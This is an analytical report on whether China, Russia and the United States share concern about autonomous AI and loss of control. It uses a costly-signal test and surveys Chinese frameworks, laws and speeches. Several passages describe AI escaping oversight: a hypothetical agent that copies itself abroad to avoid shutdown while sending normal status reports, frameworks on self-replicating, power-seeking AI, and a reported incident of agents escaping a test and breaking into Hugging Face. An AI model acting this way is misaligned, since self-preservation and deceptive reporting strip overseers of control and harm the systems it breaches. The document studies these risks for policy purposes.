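# Whether China, Russia and other states share concerns about autonomous AI, and what they have agreed

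## Two kinds of autonomous AI, and how to test whether a state shares a concern

Autonomous AI carries out tasks without a person approving each step. The term covers both software agents that write code or manage computer systems for hours at a time and weapons that find and strike targets by themselves. Many governments, including those of China and the United States, have declared that people must keep control of AI. Human control here means a person's real ability to decide on, supervise and stop what a system does. Governments disagree on how much control is enough and, less openly, on which danger it is meant to prevent.

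### Loss of control and autonomous weapons

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The concern is mainly about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general ability at a given time, because a system needs considerable skill to evade the people in charge of it. For example, an AI agent running a company's data centre might work out that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished, copy itself to rented computers abroad and keep sending normal status reports. This would involve no weapon and no order to attack. Andrew Yao, one of the scientists who lead China's AI safety institute, warned in 2025 that large models "will deceive people" once they become intelligent enough. His remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research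 Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A simple example is a drone that circles over a battlefield and dives on any radar that switches on. Such a weapon needs no general intelligence, and it may work exactly as its makers intended. The objections to it are moral and legal. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and a machine may do that badly, with nobody clearly answerable for the mistake. States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN arms treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, which means any state can block a decision by objecting.

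A large military power may regard a radar-hunting drone as fully under control, because an officer chooses where and when to launch it, but still fear an agent that hides copies of itself. A small country with no frontier developers and a hostile neighbour may fear the drone but not the agent. Some officials name both dangers. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that states must prevent "risks beyond human control" and also "autonomous machine killing". He listed them as separate items, and agreement on one would not imply agreement on the other.

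### Who builds advanced AI outside the West

How advanced a country's AI is affects how others read its government's warnings. China is closest to the American leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days between closed models and open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with the hardware can run or alter an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, from the US company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

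Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in the spring of 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap on offensive cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Moonshot model, released in October, performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network.

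The gap looks larger when measured in points. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, revised its index in October so that 60% of it uses private test sets or held-out answers, which are hard for developers to train for. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version, but on the new one Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Chinese model trailed the leaders most on a very hard exam (37% against 68%) and on scientific research tasks (34% against 63%), but it beat every American model on one of the coding tests. US companies have since released stronger models. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so nobody outside the companies knows the true gap.

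Alibaba, the other Chinese developer near the top, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. Alibaba said the model outperformed both Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). But it scored 43 points on the Artificial Analysis index, three below Kimi, as the Brazilian site TecStudio reported in *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

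Russia is further behind. Its two main developers are Sber, the country's largest bank, and Yandex, its largest internet company. Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Russia's place in AI, names their flagship models as GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and YandexGPT Pro 5.1. It also describes a severe shortage of computing power, since Russian factories can mass-produce only chips of 90 to 180 nanometres, a technology some two decades old. Executives at both companies admit the lag, according to the headline of BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber, told the state news service Vesti that the lag was about six months behind Chinese models and about twelve behind the best American ones, mainly because of access to chips (Фещук, 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей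 в России*). His figures are best read as rough, because he has an interest in making the gap look small and they imply that China lags the United States by six months, twice what Raschka found.

India, South Korea and the Gulf states also build models, but theirs are further from the frontier. Six models lead at least one of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index, and they are five American models and Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) studied India and the United Arab Emirates and concluded that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for most nations, though they need not depend on Washington or Beijing. South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The head of Stanford University's AI Index advised it to build specialised models for industry and leave competition over very large general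 models to the United States and China, according to *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"* (김, 2026) in ZDNet Korea.

### What it means to share a concern

Two governments can use the same sentence about AI and still have little in common. Three questions separate the ways in which this happens.

After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced talks on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get ahold of these models". A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of expert comments, saw cautious grounds for optimism in this. Bessent was describing misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm, whereas loss of control can happen without such a person. The two governments could therefore agree on every measure against terrorists without discussing whether a model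 might escape the control of the company that built it.

A state may share a concern without ranking it as high. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it judged too destabilising for cybersecurity to release to the public. Another ChinaFile contributor describes a mixed reaction in China, where people worried about the country's own cyber defences and also felt new urgency to develop comparable offensive tools. The fear was probably sincere, and it sped work up. A government may also rank the danger from AI below economic growth or political stability, both of which Xi treats as top priorities.

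One test is whether states want the same remedy. Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, speaking at Davos in January 2025, called for robust rules under the framework of the United Nations. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements at home and direct talks with Beijing. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for such talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, whose name uses the administration's preferred term for AI. Others want pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of stronger AI so that safety work can keep up. A pacing agreement would need verification, which means ways for the parties to check that the others comply, and a government that fully accepts the danger may still refuse foreign inspectors.

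### Four grades of evidence

Answers to these questions can rest on very different kinds of proof. From weakest to strongest:

1. **A public statement.** Speeches, joint declarations and votes belong here. Much depends on the speaker: a head of state commits a government more than an ambassador does, and a university scientist does not commit it at all. MIRI's collection mixes all of these. It is also a selection by a group that hopes for cooperation, so it can show that Chinese leaders have voiced the fear but not how often they have voiced others.
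2. **An official policy or standard.** A plan or technical standard costs staff time, and it tells ministries and companies what the leadership wants. Nobody has to obey it. The 30-day review before release that the White House set up by executive order in 2026 is of this kind, because companies take part voluntarily.
3. **A rule that binds the state's own companies or forces.** Here the state accepts a cost at home, such as a delayed product or a restricted weapon, and punishes those who disobey.
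4. **An advantage given up.** A state leaves a model untrained or a weapon unbuilt although it could have had it, or opens its laboratories to inspectors from a rival.

Each measure needs one mark for the danger it addresses and a separate grade for how strong it is as evidence of concern. China's government has issued dozens of regulatory documents on generative AI, some of them binding, but a ChinaFile contributor observes that Chinese regulation of cyberspace has focused on the information environment and the market, and that the AI rules mostly do not address the technology's longer-term results. A censorship rule is strong evidence that a state is concerned about speech, but it is no evidence of concern about runaway systems. A serious subject does not raise the grade either. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons, but the agreement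 still counts only as a public statement because it includes no means of checking compliance.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender and commits them to nothing. Such a message can still be truthful and useful when neither side gains by misleading the other, as when two drivers who meet on a narrow road wave to settle who goes left. It is less informative when the sender would benefit from being believed whether or not the message is true. A government that fears losing control of AI has reason to say so at the UN, but so does one that has no such fear and wants to look responsible, win over smaller countries or slow a rival. Listeners learn little from the speech because both governments would give it.

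A costly signal is an act that shows a real concern because a state without that concern would not pay its price. The condition is simple to write down. Let *C* be the cost of the act. Let *G* be what a state without the fear would gain by it, for instance a better reputation, and let *F* be what a state with the fear would gain, which includes the added safety. The act separates the two kinds of state only if

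*G* < *C* < *F*.

If *C* is below *G*, everyone performs the act and it proves nothing. If *C* is above *F*, not even frightened governments perform it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks a government is equally likely to fear or not fear loss of control. If both kinds of government would make a certain speech, hearing it leaves the probability of fear at 50%. Now suppose that 60% of fearful governments would adopt a certain burdensome rule, and 10% of the others would. Adoption raises the probability of fear to about 86%, while failure to adopt lowers it only to about 31%. Failure to adopt is weaker evidence because a fearful government may hold back if it doubts that rivals would follow.

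The sacrifice also has to be one that only this fear would explain. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, unlike those of its earlier flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). A company worried about loss of control might well do that, since it can withdraw a closed model but not a published one. But Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), so it would have a commercial reason to keep the weights closed even if it had no safety worries. Publishing a model's weights is just as hard to interpret. Frolov describes Sber's openness with its models as a tool of influence on the world market, and the British institute credits open weights with real benefits, including safety research.

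### The word anquan

Translation adds a difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually keep the two apart. AI safety is about harm from a system's own behaviour, including loss of control, while AI security is about attackers, theft and, for many governments, threats to the state. A Chinese official can talk about AI *anquan* without choosing between these meanings, but a translator has to pick one.

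Translations of *anquan* vary even within one ministry. In the English version of its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's foreign ministry wrote of "AI development, security, and governance". In July 2025 it called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". The Chinese text uses *anquan* in both places, but a reader who relied on the English might conclude that Beijing had moved from worrying about national security to worrying about dangerous machines.

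A reader can also make the opposite error, taking every "security" to mean censorship or espionage and missing a passage about systems that escape control. It is safer to check what a document lists under *anquan*, which may include leaked data, forbidden content, cyberattacks or a model that resists shutdown. Chinese also has a narrower term, *shikong* (失控), for something that has gone out of control. Russian has the same ambiguity, since *bezopasnost* covers both safety and security.

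### Xi and Putin on control

Statements by two presidents show why the sorting matters. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI "always under human control". Vladimir Putin has warned that foreigners could press a button and stop the systems Russia depends on. Both men speak of control, so a short news report could easily present them as sharing one concern.

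Xi's words, read literally, describe a system that people in general can no longer govern. He also mentioned abuse and malicious use, so loss of control was one danger among several, and he did not specify which humans should hold the control. The danger Putin describes is a system that perfectly obeys somebody else. When Zhang Jun addressed the Security Council in 2023, he wanted mankind to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang sees the button as a safeguard, whereas Putin sees it as a threat because the wrong people control it.

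The remedies differ accordingly, and one can undo the other. A shutdown switch held by the developer helps against loss of control, but a Russian bank that rents an American model would see that switch as what Putin described. With open-weight models, no foreigner can turn off a copy on a server in Moscow, but no one can recall it if it proves dangerous. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) attributes the appeal of these models to their low cost and to firms' ability to run them on domestic infrastructure.

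Xi's speech by itself is a public statement, the lowest grade. Russia has gone further, with a binding rule. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) describes a new law that puts domestic models under state control. The law addresses a fear of dependence and offers little evidence that Moscow fears AI itself, so its higher grade doesn't show that Russia is more worried than China about autonomous AI.

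### Calls for rules from a state that is behind

A sceptic could say that China's warnings and its appeals for global rules may be tactical, because the country that is second in a race gains if the leader has to slow down. Some American critics expect Beijing to use talks as a pretext for objecting to US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. The ChinaFile contributor who reports this view concedes that it may be true, and recalls that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation at the two countries' only round of official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024.

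The objection has force, but it assumes that a follower always gains when the leader slows, and followers also benefit from the leader's work. Another ChinaFile contributor argues that Chinese laboratories take their idea of the frontier from Silicon Valley and, to some degree, train their models on the output of American ones. Frolov similarly argues that a lag of six to twelve months lets Sber's engineers in Russia do the same work for far less money. If the leader paused, both countries would lose some of these benefits. A state that is behind can also be both frightened and calculating. Both motives then push it the same way, and we can't tell from its speeches which is stronger.

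The best test of whether a state shares a concern is whether the rule it proposes would constrain the state itself. A limit set just above China's present level would restrain only American companies, while a duty to test every model before release would immediately apply to Moonshot and Alibaba. Imposing such a duty at home without waiting for Washington is also evidence of concern, as is letting outsiders check compliance. In negotiations, a delegation that asks for restraint in return for its own gives better evidence of concern than one that repeatedly raises chips.

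Another check is whether the appeals fade as the gap closes, as they should if their only purpose is to slow the leader. By the British estimates, the gap shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, yet Xi gave his warning in Shanghai one day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model. This is modest evidence against the sceptic, but China has never held the lead, and a government's conduct once it is ahead would be much better evidence.

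### The same test for the United States

A state that leads in AI may oppose rules that would end its lead and support those that would preserve it. When Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration opposed restrictions on frontier developers, arguing that American companies had to be free to compete with China. Some of its members changed their tone after the Mythos announcement in April 2026 because they were worried about cyberattacks, and the executive order with its voluntary review followed. By the middle of 2026, federal action gave no better evidence of concern about loss of control than Beijing's did.

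Export controls could reflect a fear of runaway AI or only a wish to stay ahead. They look more like a costly signal, since American chipmakers lose sales because of them, but a government that cared only about staying ahead would willingly accept that loss. McGuire and the council's president, Michael Froman, discussed, among other subjects, how the United States could maintain its technological advantage, and that aim is enough to explain the controls.

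The closest American example of giving up an advantage came from a company, Anthropic, which passed up customers by holding Mythos back from general release. Its stated reason was again cybersecurity, and it did supply the model to the US government and a limited number of other organisations. Chinese officials asked for access and did not get it. Someone in Washington who had never thought about loss of control could have been content with that outcome.

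## What the Chinese state says and does about losing control of AI

Chinese officials have called for controllable AI since 2017, but no official document described AI escaping control until 2024. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and called for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. The word for controllable, *kekong* (可控), has stayed in Chinese AI policy since then without a fixed meaning. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A censored chatbot running on Chinese chips could count as controllable in all these senses even if nobody had examined what it might do on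 its own.

China's official wording on losing control of AI gradually became more specific. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the foreign ministry wrote that AI should always remain under human control. In September 2024, a standards committee under the internet regulator described a future AI that seeks power. The newsletter Geopolitechs reported that Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in July 2025 that Xi Jinping had spoken of a technology on the verge of explosive growth during a visit to Shanghai that April. Xi raised loss of control (*shikong*) at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but he was discussing future technologies in general. Arcesati writes that his first known use of the term for AI in particular was in Shanghai on 17 July 2026.

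### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, used the phrase "loss of control" once, near the end of the official English text, where he asked for constant refinement of "measures to forestall" it. Earlier, in the second of his four observations, he called for keeping AI "always under human control" through laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the same observation, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that Beijing usually directs at American export controls. His first observation encouraged open source. He did not propose slowing down, and compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

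Xi also distinguished the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. Inherent risks (*neisheng*) come from the system's own design or behaviour, and secondary risks from the way people use it. Arcesati thinks this may be a clue that Xi worries about unpredictable machines. However, she doubts that China's leaders fear what safety researchers call misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, puts more weight on the passage's position. Leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks on AI, or in a brief catch-all reference, but this time it had a prominent place. Lu connects the change with the rise of Chinese models. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of general models as a distant matter.

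The speech is only a public statement, though no one in China can make a more authoritative one. Ministries and Party writers must afterwards cite it and act on it, which might not happen after a speech by a Western leader. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected it to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Either would be a binding rule that imposes a real burden.

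### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The most detailed official account of the danger is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which exists in two versions. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), two organisations published the second version: TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which guided the project and has more power over AI and the internet than any other Chinese regulator. The framework's acknowledgements name leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. So the text reflects the views of a fairly wide circle of experts, some of whom work for the firms it would affect.

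Version 1.0, which TC260 published alone in September 2024, says nobody can rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, describes a more specific scenario, in which AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and then gather resources and seek power. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that version 2.0 has a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival and development.

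The second version is also more concrete about remedies. A new appendix on trustworthy AI opens with loss of control and asks for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", the framework suggests circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and a one-click control that lets an operator halt it. These devices address only part of the danger, because they stop only the copy they are connected to, and the framework also describes a system that has already copied itself elsewhere.

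Misuse gets more attention than before. The paper warns that models absorb knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles during training, and that terrorists could retrieve it. It recommends keeping sensitive material in these fields out of the training data. It calls this danger "loss of control" over knowledge and capabilities, although the danger does not involve AI disobeying people. A search for the phrase in Chinese documents will therefore also return some passages about terrorists using AI.

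Version 2.0 contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models. A flaw in a published base model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. The only countermeasure is for developers and evaluators to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. It also doesn't address the deeper conflict between one-click control and open-weight models, which is that the control can't reach copies run by strangers. Ten months later, Xi was still encouraging open source.

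The revised version also adds a prediction that demand for traditional labour will fall significantly, and a proposal to grade each AI system by its level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its use. Regulators in fields such as finance or health could then adapt the grades to their own sectors. Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading scheme into a formal standard.

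The framework is non-binding, so it counts as a policy on the four-grade scale. In China, such guidance can quickly lead to standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and some were in force by the autumn of 2025. However, the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention deal with labelling AI-generated content, so the guidance on loss of control had not yet reached that stage.

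Sheehan and Singer conclude that the document was written mainly for a domestic audience, although both versions came with official English translations and version 2.0 says that the first served China's global initiative. The CAC released version 2.0 during China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. A mainly domestic audience counts against the idea that the passage on runaway AI is only diplomacy, since a government has less to gain from impressing its own standards committees than from impressing foreigners.

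### How high the danger ranks

Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and a place on the list reveals nothing about priority. The clearest ranking comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry with a central part in writing standards and testing models. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, describes the 58-page report that CAICT published on 24 November 2025. Its authors rank risks by the severity of the harm, the likelihood that it will occur and the maturity of the technology:

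- Dangers that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems get high priority.
- Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, because they are likely but less serious.
- Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most fields, get medium-to-low priority. The harm would be very severe, but CAICT considers it unlikely soon and the technology immature.

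The third variable pushes every danger from future AI towards the bottom of the ranking, however bad it would be, because it marks down immature technology. If only severity and likelihood counted, a catastrophe ten thousand times worse than a data leak would deserve equal attention even if it were ten thousand times less likely. The ranking amounts to a decision to wait and watch, since CAICT did ask for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

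CAICT's own tests focused on more immediate problems. Alongside the report, it published results for 15 open-source coding models, which it tested for faulty code and for help with cyberattacks. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The report also says that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions in models, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with China's laws, policies and values.

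The ranking is a year old and predates events that may have changed minds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Xi gave his speech the same month. Still, no official body has published a newer ranking that puts loss of control higher.

The security services worry more about people using AI against the state. In an essay published on 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. He also warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power and the country's political stability, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party rule* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon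 looks different from China* (2026), concludes that Beijing worries less about rogue agents than about humans who use the technology to tear society apart. She wrote just after the chief executives of several American AI companies had called for a slower pace, a call China rebuffed as "fearmongering". Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, also links China's AI race to keeping the Party in control.

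These fears can overlap. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control, and a ruling party that tolerates no rival centre of power has its own reason to dislike that. But the overlap is only partial, because a model that obeyed the Party perfectly and later stopped would have passed every test of political loyalty until then.

China's leaders also give the danger lower priority because of their economic hopes for AI. Sheehan, quoted in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), says Xi sees AI as a way to make a huge number of industries more productive, from manufacturing to scientific research. He argues that Americans read each incident as a sign of whether AGI is close, while China's leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. If he is right, a single escape from a test environment will influence Beijing less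 than Washington, and it may take a long series of escapes to change Beijing's view.

### What companies must obey

China's binding rules on AI deal mostly with subjects other than loss of control. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, hold companies responsible for what their public services produce. If a service could sway public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and then register it. Companies must also take steps to keep minors from becoming dependent on their services. Further rules, in force since September 2025, require labels on AI-generated text, images and sound. According to Sheehan and Singer, the main driver of such regulation has been control over politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and work as secondary concerns.

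These rules are a real burden on companies, and they show that Beijing can hold back a product until it passes a test. But they are weak evidence of what Beijing is doing about loss of control, because of their scope as well as their subject. The Interim Measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. That exemption covers an agent that helps engineers build the next model inside a laboratory, and such an agent could get out of control before any release.

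Joint guidelines for agents, issued by the CAC and other departments in May 2026, come closer to addressing loss of control. Developers must improve their ability to detect improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and software vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. Listed with those risks, the phrase suggests an agent that misbehaves at work, for example by deleting a customer's files, more than one that resists its makers. But much of what a company needs to detect and block a careless agent would also help against a deceptive one.

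The guidelines tell developers what they must do, but no penalty for ignoring them is publicly known. They are best graded as policy for now, though one public case of a company punished for an uncontrolled agent would justify a higher grade. The related standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but the Chinese government has not proposed the kind of monitors inside companies that Anthropic advocates. At the World AI Conference in July, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard speakers still debating basic questions, including whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from factory to end of life.

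### The AI law that does not yet exist

A law passed by the National People's Congress, China's legislature, would carry more weight than any guideline. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, and by late 2025 the subject no longer looked urgent. But IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported that a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, spoke on 31 July 2026 of speeding up the AI Law.

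The fuller announcement came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, said that China would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. According to National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026), the government will press developers and operators to disclose risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative, and regulators will regularly review the rules and replace outdated ones. Wang also promised transition periods, help with compliance costs and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try products under supervision with more room for error. He spoke at length about jobs, fraud, the protection of children and emotional dependence on chatbots.

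Wang cited several AI safety incidents around the world that year as a reason for countries to cooperate, and said that a Chinese model had recently helped to deal with one of them, according to Sina Finance's *人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). He was probably referring to the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company investigated with an open-weight model from China's Z.AI.

凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news portal Phoenix, calls the announcement a "safety valve" for runaway AI and one of the most comprehensive frameworks in the world. The plan has no published text, so this praise is generous. A day later, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no dedicated national law on AI. Local legislatures have acted first, and *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in Xinhua's state-run weekly magazine 瞭望, presents their work as exploratory work for later national rules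 on AI safety. The November announcement is therefore a policy and a promise of a binding rule.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led one of two unofficial drafts of an AI law, has proposed a much stronger "safety valve". He wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of a high-risk AI technology, under strict conditions to prevent officials from abusing it. He cites scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a comprehensive AI law is needed. If his clause became law, it would be the first binding Chinese rule aimed directly at loss of control.

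### Which ministries hold power over AI

No single Chinese body is in charge of the danger. Each of those below approaches it from its own business.

| Body | Power over AI | What it has done about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Registers public AI services and polices their content | Guided both frameworks and issued the agent guidelines with other departments |
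| Planning agency (NDRC) | Sets economic plans and speaks for the government on AI legislation | Promised life-cycle safety standards |
| Industry ministry (MIIT) | Runs industrial policy; its think tank CAICT tests models | CAICT ranked the danger medium-to-low |
| Science ministry | Supports research and sets ethics rules | Convened an expert committee on AI governance |
| Market regulator (SAMR) | Coordinates technical standards | Works mainly on other risks, such as deepfakes |
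| Ministry of State Security | Counters spying and subversion | Warns mainly of hostile use |
| Foreign ministry | Negotiates abroad | Put "human control" into China's global initiative |
| State Council and National People's Congress | Issue regulations and pass laws | Have not yet passed an AI law |

The CAC matters most in daily practice. It is also an arm of the Party, and its main experience is in policing information. Little of the market regulator's work on standards concerns runaway systems. The regulator has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 49 are for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing, and the other 29 cover common subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness. The regulator singled out two risks in generative AI, deepfakes and the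 "poisoning" of models with bad data.

Zhou describes the whole arrangement as fragmented, with weak enforcement and unclear authority. That would make it harder to respond to an emergency. The CAC can order a public chatbot offline, but it is much less clear who would order a laboratory to stop a training run, or on what legal ground.

### The scientists and CnAISDA

The officials took the scenario of a power-seeking machine from Chinese scientists, who had discussed it with foreign colleagues for years. The most prestigious of these scientists is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In 2024 he and Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper in the journal *Science*, with foreign colleagues. They warned of an irreversible loss of human control and asked governments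 to be ready to halt development if models showed worrying abilities.

Xue has the closer connection to government, since he chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences raised the risk of human extinction before the UN Security Council in 2023. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises. The report, to which about 40 experts contributed, proposed emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the use of a dangerous model. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention its safety. AI Safety in China infers that experts were driving discussion of the subject and that political leaders had not yet taken it up.

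Yao, Xue and other senior figures also back the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Accounts differ on when it was founded, partly because it grew out of existing institutions. The firmest date is February 2025, when its representatives introduced it in Paris around the time of the AI summit there. It is closer to a research network, as its Chinese name describes it, because Tsinghua, CAICT and other members keep their own staff and budgets.

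CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a Chinese partner to talk to, brings Chinese specialists together and passes advice to the government. It has no known power to demand access to a company's unreleased model or to delay a release. The British institute can't compel companies either, but it is a government body with its own large testing staff. CnAISDA is therefore evidence that Beijing accepts scientific exchange about the danger, but weaker evidence that Beijing has built an institution to contain it. Its existence counts as policy at most, and its members' warnings are public statements that don't commit the state.

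Their influence is easier to see in the wording of official texts. The experts at the World Internet Conference wrote of "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development". The CAC website's commentary on Framework 2.0 used nearly the same phrase. A year later, the Party's own journal referred to a danger to human survival.

### The Qiushi essay

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the Communist Party's theory journal, which officials read for guidance on the leadership's thinking. Its 16 November 2026 issue carried Qing Yuan's essay on the governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). After discussing deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and weapons, Qing Yuan turns to something "even more alarming", writing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ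 from human expectations and might even threaten human survival. On 27 November the journal's website republished the first part of the essay, with this passage intact, as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), or "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The article also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*) can also mean, more loosely, a burst of progress. The second caution doesn't soften the essay much, because the same sentence also mentions goals at odds with human expectations and a threat to survival.

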